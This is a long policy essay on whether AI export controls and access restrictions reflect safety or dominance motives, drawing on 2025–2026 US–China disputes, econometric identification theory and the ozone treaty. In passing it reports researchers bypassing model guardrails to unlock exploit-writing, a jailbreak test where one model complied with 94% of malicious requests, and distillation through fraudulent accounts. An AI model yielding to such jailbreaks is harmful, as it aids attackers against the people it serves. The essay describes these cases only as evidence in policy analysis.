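# Telling safety motives from dominance motives in AI restrictions

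## What is in dispute when an AI restriction is called a cover for dominance?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called on developers to slow their work on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed him. Amodei also wanted Washington to keep withholding advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Within two days an editorial in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, dismissed the proposal as "self-serving" and, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest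 list. On the day of the editorial, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that included one of Amodei's own worries, AI that improves itself beyond human control. Both sides thus publicly acknowledged the danger but disagreed about why the Americans wanted this particular remedy.

The dispute predates that exchange. The states and firms already at the frontier, the incumbents, have a large say in who else may obtain chips, models and permission to train, and they usually cite safety or security when they refuse. The late entrants, who want to reach the frontier or just use what others have built there, often reply that safety is a pretext. Taken strictly, this means the incumbent would have adopted the same restriction even without the stated reason, a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

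### The kinds of restriction

Most of the argument has been about hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and only a few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before shipping such goods to certain countries or buyers. The United States began to restrict China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment in Donald Trump's first term and has widened the controls since, as GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recounts. The Netherlands and Japan, where major toolmakers are based, have adopted their own controls. These measures limit how fast a Chinese company can add chips but don't take away the ones it already owns.

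The US government can also restrict a single firm's access to American technology by putting it on the Commerce Department's Entity List. It added the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019. In March 2025 it added 80 companies, more than 50 of them based in China, saying they sought expertise in supercomputing, AI and quantum technology for military purposes.

Controls on model weights, by contrast, in practice restrict access to the model itself. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recover the copy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

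A customer who uses a model over the internet never holds the weights. For years the Commerce Department did not treat this remote access as an export, and companies relied on three of its advisory opinions saying so. That changed on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown lawyers in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. By the end of the month the department had lifted all the controls, though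 the German broadcaster DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

AI companies impose limits without any government order. Their terms of service exclude whole countries, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused customers that are more than half owned by companies from places it does not serve, including China, wherever the customer is based. Some users get around these bans. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Beijing company Moonshot AI, involving hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Developers can use such exchanges for distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a stronger one.

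International licences for frontier training exist only as proposals. Typically, an international body, or national regulators under a treaty, would have to approve any training run above a certain size, usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about what a good data-centre chip of 2023 manages in training, would need some 800 years to reach that total, while ten thousand of them would need about a month. Regulators concerned about large training runs therefore also watch for large orders of chips. A licensing threshold may favour developers that already have models above it, since they may get to keep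 those models while later developers have to apply, even though it looks neutral because it doesn't single out any country.

### Three hazards that go by the name of safety

Whether any of these rules looks like a safety measure depends on which danger its author has in mind, and people on both sides tend to switch between at least three dangers.

One risk is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. This risk does not depend on the developer's nationality. A government that feared it would restrict its own companies at least as tightly as foreign ones, since a leading country's own laboratories are likely to reach the dangerous systems first. It would also want rules tied to what a model can do. Cutting one rival off from chips helps only indirectly, for instance if it gives the leading country more time and that country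 uses the time to be careful.

Misuse by criminals or terrorists calls for different remedies. In these cases the system does what the user asks, and the user wants to do something like break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen. The natural remedies are to check who customers are, refuse a short list of dangerous tasks, and secure the model weights. Nationality is weak evidence of whether a customer is a criminal, and many criminals are domestic.

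The danger may instead be that a hostile state uses AI for military, intelligence or repressive purposes. This is the only hazard for which restricting AI by country makes obvious sense. Such a rule would spare allies and let the restricting state continue its own development at full speed. A late entrant would expect the same rule from a state that simply wanted to stay ahead.

The trigger, legal ground and scope of the June 2026 order did not match. On the public account, the trigger was a misuse risk. Researchers had found a way round the models' guardrails that opened up their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, and an American could use it as easily as anyone else. The legal ground was the third hazard, the risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The rule itself covered every foreigner in the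 world. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing in Mondaq, think the reported capabilities gave the worry about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but they call a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

That mismatch alone does not show a wish for dominance. Officials in a hurry write blunt rules whatever their motives, and the department dropped this one within three weeks. Anthropic, itself an incumbent, also objected, saying that the same standard applied across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation about a motive unrelated to foreigners, that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

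### Two motives and one behaviour

From here on, someone has a safety motive for a restriction if they want it because it lowers the risk of serious harm from AI, whoever would cause or suffer the harm. They have a dominance motive if they want it because it preserves or widens their own lead, beyond what lowering that risk requires.

Under the last clause, an official who wants her country to stay ahead can still have a safety motive, even if she constantly talks about staying ahead. She has one if she wants the lead because she believes a rival's army would otherwise get a decisive weapon, and would lose interest in it once that danger had gone. A colleague who would still want the lead has a dominance motive, though both may sign the same memo. Because the definition covers harms "whoever would cause or suffer" them, an official who counts only the harms that foreigners might do, and dismisses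 the same harms from companies at home, doesn't fully meet it.

An outsider may struggle to tell the two motives apart because they can be observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same observable behaviour. Suppose the owner of the only bakery on a street objects when a second bakery applies for a permit, saying the street can't take more delivery vans. She may be worried about the vans or about losing customers. Either worry would lead her to object, so neither her objection nor the warmth with which she talks about traffic is evidence for one over the other. Then a florist with just as many vans applies. Worry about vans would lead her to object again, but worry about customers would not, so her silence would be evidence that she was protecting her business. Motives are equivalent only relative to the behaviour observed so far, and most of the work of telling them apart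 is finding a case where they predict different behaviour.

### What the parties have said

GovAI quotes an executive order, which Trump signed in January 2025, that makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order goes on to give the purposes as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. This is weaker evidence against a safety motive than critics think, because a country that wants a lead for national security may want it for safety. Competitiveness is harder to explain that way. The order does at least show that the late entrants did not invent the aim of dominance.

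American officials have been less forthcoming about particular restrictions. Lutnick's June letter cited statutes but, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. When he withdrew them, he referred to his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. In July, officials emphasized a further reason, the alleged theft of intellectual property. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model, which Moonshot denied, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Bessent complained that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI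 hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Such theft is a real grievance but not a safety argument, since a state could object to it just as strongly if AI were harmless.

Chinese officials have accused two American administrations of using AI restrictions to preserve US dominance. When the Biden government tightened controls on chips and model parameters in January 2025, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Washington had stretched the concept of national security and was trying to keep its hegemony by sorting countries into a hierarchy. Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be a game for wealthy nations and individuals". The commerce ministry objected that the controls also interfered with third countries' normal trade with China. In July 2026, the same ministry responded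 to Bessent and Kratsios by speaking of "AI hegemonism" and promising countermeasures.

State media put it more bluntly. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) describes Washington's logic as "China must not lead", with the US treating any field in which China catches up as a threat and responding with suppression. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, also likened the June order to the Cold War. A more careful Chinese account, from Fudan University, identifies a different aim in each of three American presidential terms. The first was to keep technology from particular Chinese firms, the second was to control the critical inputs to frontier AI in China, and the latest is also to get the rest of the world to adopt American systems. That last aim is hard to explain by any of the three hazards,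 though an American official might answer that countries running American systems are easier to keep secure.

Guo was making two complaints, and they need different answers. One is about the motive for the controls. The other is that they deprive developing countries of their right to technological progress, which would be just as true if every official in Washington sincerely feared rogue AI. As for motive, a government that is shut out has reason to allege a pretext whether or not there is one, and the accusation is about as easy to make as the justification it answers.

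Some of the more telling reactions came from governments that are friendly to Washington but still lost access in June. Euronews' *IA : Bruxelles met en garde Washington sur les restrictions visant Anthropic* (2026) reported that the European Commission issued a warning within two days. At the G7 summit that week, French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he also said democracies want to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes. So Macron accepted the hostile-state argument but disputed that it applied to France, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. The summit's leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" that would let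 them bypass the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

India hardly raised the question of motive. After talks in Washington, its IT secretary, S. Krishnan, told reporters that the Americans were concerned about how powerful the models were and how people might use them, and he did not dispute this. He objected on practical grounds, saying in Financial Express' *Pax Silica Summit* that if Indian public services are to run on American models, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". The Americans assured him that they would not withdraw access once granted, but he said in Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access* that India would have to wait and see how that worked in practice.

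## Why do safety and dominance recommend the same measures?

The bakery owner's neighbours could learn nothing about her motive until the florist applied. Economists had the same difficulty with prices early in the twentieth century, and they have since worked out fairly exactly when behaviour can reveal its causes. They call this the problem of identification, which is whether even unlimited evidence could single out one explanation.

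### Why more evidence doesn't always help

The textbook case is the market for a single good. Buyers want less of it as the price rises, sellers offer more, and an observer sees only the prices and quantities at which they trade. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who knows the true demand and supply equations. He adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. Every recorded sale fits both true equations, apart from random shifts, so it fits the mixture as well. As long as the fake demand curve slopes downward, nobody can detect the change by collecting more sales data, which makes the true and altered pairs of equations observationally equivalent.

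People also make this mistake in practice. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) credits the economist Philip Wright with noticing in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand.

Koopmans uses rainfall to rule out the prankster's fake demand curve. Suppose the good is a crop, and rainfall changes how much farmers can offer but not how much buyers want. As rainfall varies from season to season, supply shifts and demand stays put, so the sales trace out the demand curve. The prankster can no longer fake it, because any supply he mixes in brings rainfall with it, and rainfall has no place in a demand equation. Rainfall can't identify the supply curve, which requires something that shifts only demand, such as buyers' incomes. The method also works only if rain affects the harvest and doesn't affect the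 buyers, and the observer has to assume the second condition rather than infer it from the data.

An official's choice shows whether she was motivated by safety or dominance only if the two motives would have favored different options among those she had. *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) gives a general condition for when evidence can distinguish the value of an unknown quantity from nearby values. For a single unknown, the test is whether a small change in its value would make the observations more or less likely. If an official could care somewhat more about safety and still make all the same choices, her choices can't show exactly how much she cares.

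Sometimes two explanations can't be told apart until circumstances change. In the 1970s, macroeconomists disagreed about whether a government could steady the economy by adjusting the money supply. In one model, output responded to past changes in the money supply. In the other, it responded only to changes that surprised people, so a predictable policy had no effect on output. Thomas Sargent proved in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1976) that the two models fit the data equally well as long as the authorities follow a single policy rule. He explains in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* that only evidence from before and after a change of rule can separate them. He and Salih Neftci found such a change in the United States in 1965. They rejected the hypothesis that the first model stayed the same across the change, but narrowly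 failed to reject it for the second. Sargent called this evidence fragmentary.

### The same ban on two menus

This example and its numbers are invented. An official gives safety a weight w, between 0 and 1, and gives her country's lead, wanted for its own sake, the remaining weight 1 − w. Her motive is purely safety at w = 1 and purely dominance at w = 0. She scores each option on safety and on her country's lead, multiplies each score by its weight, and picks the option with the highest total.

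| Option | Safety | Lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales to a rival | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Capability test binding everyone | 8 | −1 | 9w − 1 |
| Subsidy to domestic labs | −2 | 7 | 7 − 9w |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only alternative to the ban is doing nothing, the ban scores 6 against 0 whatever the value of w. A pure altruist and a pure nationalist would therefore both choose it, so an observer learns nothing about w from the choice.

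On the full menu, the ban beats the test when 6 > 9w − 1, or w < 7/9, and beats the subsidy when 6 > 7 − 9w, or w > 1/9. Choosing the ban therefore rules out only the purest motives, those with weights closest to 0 or 1. Someone who had thought every weight equally likely would lower their average guess from 1/2 to 4/9, which is too small a change to justify an accusation. In econometric terms, the choice identifies a set of weights rather than a single one.

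The test and the subsidy help identify the official's motive in different ways, much like rain and income in the crop market. Without the test on the menu, choosing the ban is compatible with every safety weight above 1/9, including a pure safety motive, and without the subsidy it is compatible with every weight below 7/9, including a pure dominance motive. A fifth option could narrow the range further. Suppose it combines the ban with compulsory testing at home and scores 9 for safety and 2 for lead. Its total is 7w + 2, which beats the plain ban whenever w is above 4/7. If an official had that option and still chose the plain ban, observers could infer that her safety weight was between 1/9 and 4/7, rather than between 1/9 and 7/9.

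In practice, outsiders rarely know which options a decision-maker had. The US Commerce Department can refuse an export licence, but it can't impose a capability test on every laboratory in the world. When it refuses a licence, its only alternative may have been to do nothing, in which case the refusal is almost worthless as evidence of motive. A president or a legislature has less of this excuse, because they can create new options. Leaving a binding test off the agenda for years is itself a choice, though a negotiator who thought the other side would cheat might make it for safety's sake. The example also assumes that one person with one weight makes the decision, whereas real restrictions usually come from coalitions whose members want them for different reasons.

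### One chip, two effects

The ban serves both safety and dominance because a data-centre chip can train a model that writes malware or one that folds proteins, and it makes its owner richer and better armed either way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare chips to uranium because whoever controls the supply can limit who builds dangerous things. They also expect countries with more chips to outcompete others economically, since a large stock of chips running capable AI would do the work of a skilled workforce. A government that withholds chips from a foreign laboratory therefore limits dangerous development and holds back an economic competitor, even if it wants only one of these results.

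Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disastrous accident over some period. (These numbers are invented too.) The chance of at least one accident is about 23%. If chip controls stop two of the five, it falls to about 14%. This is a gain in safety, and if the two are Chinese, the United States also has two fewer competitors. Stopping two American developers would have cut the risk by just as much. Someone who cared only about accidents would have no reason to prefer stopping the Chinese developers unless they were more careless.

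Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition between the United States and China, argues that Chinese laboratories have weaker safety practices than American ones. It reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, in which researchers used a common technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. It adds that Chinese laboratories often release their models' weights, which allows others to remove any safeguards.

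If these differences are typical, people who cared only about safety would still single out Chinese developers. But the differences mostly concern misuse. Refusal tests don't measure whether a company is losing control of its own systems, which may happen even if its models refuse to help criminals. The figures therefore support checks on releases and safeguards more directly than they support a limit on chips, though a laboratory with fewer chips will also have fewer dangerous models to release.

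Hendrycks and his co-authors partly separate safety from competitiveness by assigning them different measures. In their strategy, governments track chips and stop smuggling to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, while domestic chipmaking serves competitiveness. Rogue actors are not serious commercial competitors, so a chip rule that applied only to them would be good evidence of a safety motive. A rule that also covers a country that is both a possible source of harm and a serious competitor could serve both purposes.

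### A lead as time for caution

Safety can also be a reason to want the lead itself. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel they have to release models sooner and skip precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A developer that is a year ahead can spend three months on tests without losing its lead. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months" and thought that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

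A lead like that gives the leader a limited time to be more cautious than its rival. Suppose the leader releases two models a year and tests each of them for three months longer than its rival would. If the two are otherwise equally fast, the leader loses six months of its lead every year. An 18-month lead would last three years, and a six-month lead would last one. After that, the leader has to stop being careful, persuade the rival to be careful too, or slow the rival down further. Chip controls are one way to do that, so someone who wants time for caution may want to keep tightening them.

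Anthropic also expects a lead to help with persuasion. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they will go best when the United States has a large advantage. This is plausible, because the stronger side in a negotiation often gets better terms. But that advantage also gives the weaker side a reason to put off talks until it has caught up, and to suspect that the stronger side will use an agreement to preserve its lead.

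All of this implies that the leader should be willing to use up its lead, and Anthropic's paper is less clear about this than it might be. In the scenario it hopes for, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is still growing, and the "breathing room" lets democracies set rules and norms. A leader that used its lead to run extra tests would expect the lead to shrink, or at least to grow more slowly than it could. The scenario also leaves Chinese AI companies with almost no customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic's reason is that cheap Chinese data centres would give Beijing influence over the countries that use them, but Anthropic would be selling into the same markets itself. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 fits the argument better, because it combines the chip controls with a slowdown among the leaders.

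### Leads that don't last

Any plan to use a lead in AI assumes that the lead will last long enough. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that it won't, because AI capabilities spread quickly, as software does. He cites a 2025 index in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He mainly criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop its safety rules to stay ahead. If the lead disappears within months, the country has permanently given up those rules for a brief advantage.

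This is a strong objection to deregulation and a weaker one to chip controls, because a government can refuse to sell chips abroad and still regulate its own laboratories strictly. But the same fear of China supports both the controls and the case against domestic rules. Abiri's example is a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress considered in 2025 but did not enact. Its supporters warned that the United States would lose the race without it. They were proposing to give up caution for the sake of the lead, which is the reverse of what Anthropic's argument recommends. The ban on state regulation looks more like the subsidy in the invented example than like the chip ban, so support for it would be better evidence of a dominance motive than support for the chip ban.

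Anthropic accepts that Chinese laboratories are close behind but argues that they have kept up by smuggling chips, renting computing power in other countries and distilling American models. It therefore treats the short lead as a reason for tighter controls, whereas Abiri treats it as what anyone should expect of a technology that spreads like software. Both accounts predict a small gap for as long as the controls can be evaded, so a small gap can't decide between them. The disagreement has the same form as Sargent's, and settling it would take a period of much tighter controls. If the gap stayed small even then, that would count against Anthropic's account.

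Another worry is that denial makes the race worse. A country that can't buy chips has more reason to make them, and one that fears being shut out later has a reason to start now. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. It also cites a projection that the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The dates show that the controls didn't start China's effort, but the controls may still have sped it up. The projection is better evidence, because it suggests that any extra effort the controls provoked has not been enough to close the gap in hardware. Countries that aren't rivals can react the same way, as Macron's promise of more money for French AI showed.

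Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to respond to a state's rush for AI dominance with sabotage, a more dangerous reaction than extra spending. They argue that all states suffer if the state loses control of its system, and that its peers have reason to fear for their survival if it keeps control. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. On this reasoning, a large lead could bring about the confrontation it was meant to prevent.

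That danger doesn't depend on why the leader wants to be ahead. Beijing can't observe Washington's motives any better than other outsiders can, so it has to plan for the chance that a lead built for caution will later serve another purpose. Promises to use the lead carefully won't help much, since a state that wanted dominance would make the same promises.

These disagreements about facts make it harder to read motives. In the invented example, an observer who believes chip bans provoke racing might give the ban a safety score of 2 instead of 6. By his scoring, the ban's total is 6 − 4w, which beats the test only when w is below 7/13. When he sees an official choose the ban from the full menu, he concludes that she puts at least 46% of her weight on the lead. But she still scores the ban at 6 for safety, and her real weight on the lead may be only 30%. He has mistaken a disagreement about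 the ban's effects for a difference in motive. Late entrants who think denial is obviously dangerous, and who infer bad faith because Washington does it anyway, may be making this mistake.

### When a rival's lead is itself the danger

Many supporters of the controls value a lead as a means to safety and also count a rival's lead as one of the harms to prevent. Anthropic calls the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI "among the greatest threats" to a successful transition to powerful AI, citing surveillance in Xinjiang, hacking and the Chinese army's plans for AI. If that is right, keeping China behind lowers the risk of serious harm almost by definition. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue more generally that states, with no central authority to protect them, try to preserve their relative power out of a need to protect themselves rather than "a desire for dominance".

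Surprisingly little of this is enough to change the official's choice in the invented example. Let m be the share of what she counts as safety that is just staying ahead of the rival. Her safety score for any option is then (1 − m) times the old safety score plus m times the lead score. In her total, the old safety score therefore has a weight of w(1 − m), and the lead score has the rest. She chooses the ban from the full menu whenever w(1 − m) is between 1/9 and 7/9. If m is above 2/9, she never chooses the test that binds everyone, even if she cares only about safety. If m is above 8/9 and she cares only about safety, she chooses the subsidy.

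Worse, no set of options can now separate w from m. Suppose one official gives safety and the lead equal weight and sees no danger in the rival's lead (w = 1/2, m = 0), while a colleague cares only about safety but thinks half of it consists in staying ahead (w = 1, m = 1/2). They give the same total to every option in the table and any that could be added. Yet by the definitions used here, the first official has a dominance motive and the second need not have one.

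The clause "beyond what lowering that risk requires" in the definition of a dominance motive was meant to handle such cases. One way to apply it is to ask how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is specific, and a leader that reached it could in principle stop tightening restrictions or start using up its lead. Anyone who kept asking for a larger lead would have to explain why. But if any extra power makes a state a little more secure, as the reasoning about relative power suggests, then no lead is ever more than enough, and the clause can't limit its size.

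A safety motive covers harm "whoever would cause or suffer" it, and this clause is more useful when applied to the reason a rival's lead is dangerous. That reason may be that no state can be trusted with overwhelming power. Hendrycks and his co-authors come close to this view when they write that a state in control of a highly capable AI threatens its peers, without exempting any state. An official who trusted no state with such power would also have to worry about her own country's monopoly. She might still want to avoid falling behind, but she would have no safety reason to want a commanding lead.

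The danger may instead come from the rival's kind of government. Anthropic explicitly describes its concern as one about powerful authoritarian systems. On this view, a commanding lead over China would count as safety but a lead over France or India would not, so measures that kept those two countries dependent would need a different justification. An American could fairly reply that chips and models sold to friendly countries may leak to unfriendly ones, but this enforcement problem would justify security conditions on sales more readily than a refusal to sell.

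The clause also applies to the choice between measures. If two measures would lower the risk equally, including any risk from the rival's lead, safety gives no reason to prefer the one that leaves the leader further ahead. An official who insists on that one has a motive other than reducing risk. In practice, she will usually claim that it lowers the risk more, and outsiders may not know enough to contradict her.

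The two officials, who would make the same choice from any menu, would choose differently if the rival's government became one that nobody had reason to fear. In that case, m would fall to zero for both of them. The first would still choose the chip ban, and the second would switch to the test that binds everyone.

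## Why are mixed motives normal, and when do they matter?

The two officials could work on the same export rule for years without learning that they wanted it for different reasons. A third might only want a rule she can enforce. Asking about the motive of "Washington" or "Beijing" usually means asking about several agencies and the legislators, companies and campaigners who put pressure on them.

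In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed other agencies' proposed rules. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, because they seemed to choose the most expensive way of doing everything. As Yandle recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), many of them already knew the economics, and some companies feared he would get costly rules that applied to them abolished. He concluded that regulators were making their own jobs easier. A simple rule that treats everyone alike is easy to enforce and gives an official fewer chances to make a mistake. The American order of June 2026, which covered every foreigner in the world, looks like such a rule. If an official chose that form to avoid blame, neither safety nor dominance was the motive for choosing it.

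### Who gains from a rule

Yandle took his title from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws close legal bars and shops for a day. The two groups don't have to deceive each other or even meet.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) uses the story to predict that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group want it. The Baptists justify the rule in public and monitor its enforcement, while the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on political support. The theory also predicts the rule's form, because bootleggers care a great deal about the details. They would oppose a ban on drinking on Sundays, for example, because they would lose customers.

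Yandle's best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station, even one burning low-sulphur coal, to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. A limit on emissions would have let stations switch to cleaner coal from the western states instead. The scrubber rule protected eastern producers of dirty coal, and most environmental groups celebrated it. Yandle therefore looks for exemptions for existing plants and tougher standards for new ones as signs that both groups have influenced a rule.

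George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* gives Baptists a smaller role. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), Stigler grants that governments sometimes force regulation on an industry, but he thinks that as a rule the industry acquires it and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate it with him. The phrase usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use the state to keep out new competitors or slow their growth.

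Stigler's theory predicts rules from which firms would profit and how much power those firms have. Yandle's theory adds that a rule also needs a respectable public case, or it will probably not last. Both theories predict that some incumbent will profit from most of the rules that survive, so evidence that an American company gains from an AI restriction fits both and doesn't show whether the danger is real.

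Stigler's critics think he overclaimed, and a retrospective in ProMarket names this as his article's first weakness. Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, argued that no group gets everything it wants, because officials have to balance the interests of several. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that rules with real benefits can also hurt competition. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective. Large firms can afford this much more easily than small ones, but that doesn't mean untested medicines are harmless.

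Yandle remarks that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. This makes the theory hard to use as an accusation. If sound rules have bootleggers behind them as often as unsound ones do, we learn almost nothing about a chip ban by finding a bootlegger behind it.

### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

The best-documented case of a profitable safety rule concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for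 better science and warned of the economic cost of acting sooner. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

American consumers and regulators turned against CFC sprays anyway, while European governments mostly left their producers alone. American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the US ban and were left with factories they couldn't fill, so DuPont could not raise its real prices for more than a decade. DuPont spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005). The substitutes were more expensive, and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their estimates of the damage, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding the research.

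In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The next year, two DuPont scientists modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986 the company endorsed an international limit. In its position statement (1986), DuPont complained that neither the market nor regulation had given companies a reason to commercialize substitutes, and estimated that with the right incentives substitutes could be available in volume in about five years.

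DuPont also stood to make money. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, and that only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. The higher price would hardly affect the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont only needed governments to create a market for the substitutes by restricting CFCs.

European producers feared that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a treaty so that it could sell the result. Greenpeace later accused the whole chemical industry of preparing to control the market for replacements. Some observers also suspected that DuPont had changed its mind because its CFC patents were running out. That is unlikely, since *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates their expiry to the 1940s.

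The Americans were suspicious too. Robert Reinstein, a US trade official who negotiated part of the treaty, recalls in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the chief American negotiator thought Europe was protecting the British company ICI, which had no substitutes ready. The Europeans wanted the treaty to limit only production. They exported about 40% of what they made, so if the treaty had cut production by 40%, they could have kept their whole domestic supply by no longer selling to foreign customers. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, which they defined as production plus imports minus exports.

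Reinstein and a European counterpart worked out a compromise over dinner and beer, under which the treaty would limit both. Neither had the authority to propose it, so they got a Swedish delegate to do so. Europe agreed fairly easily, but Reinstein had to push the compromise through over the US Environmental Protection Agency's objections. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, describes a further split in the Reagan administration, between officials who wanted to extend American environmental rules to the rest of the world and neo-conservatives who distrusted both regulation and environmental treaties. A European who asked about America's motive could have got different answers from different US officials.

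The countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica soon confirmed the link between chlorine and ozone loss. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the northern hemisphere was losing ozone as well, and within a week DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs altogether. Later amendments turned the cuts into a ban. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the treaty with halting 99% of the world's production of chemicals that deplete ozone.

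The hazard was real and the treaty worked, but it also hurt small producers, especially those in developing countries, because they couldn't make the new chemicals. Developing countries got a ten-year grace period and a fund to help them switch, but the industrialized countries refused to make their companies license the technology. The late entrants therefore had a fair complaint about who would profit. DuPont didn't get everything it wanted either, much as Peltzman would have expected. Congress taxed the windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics manufacturers either switched to water-based solutions for cleaning circuit boards or stopped cleaning them.

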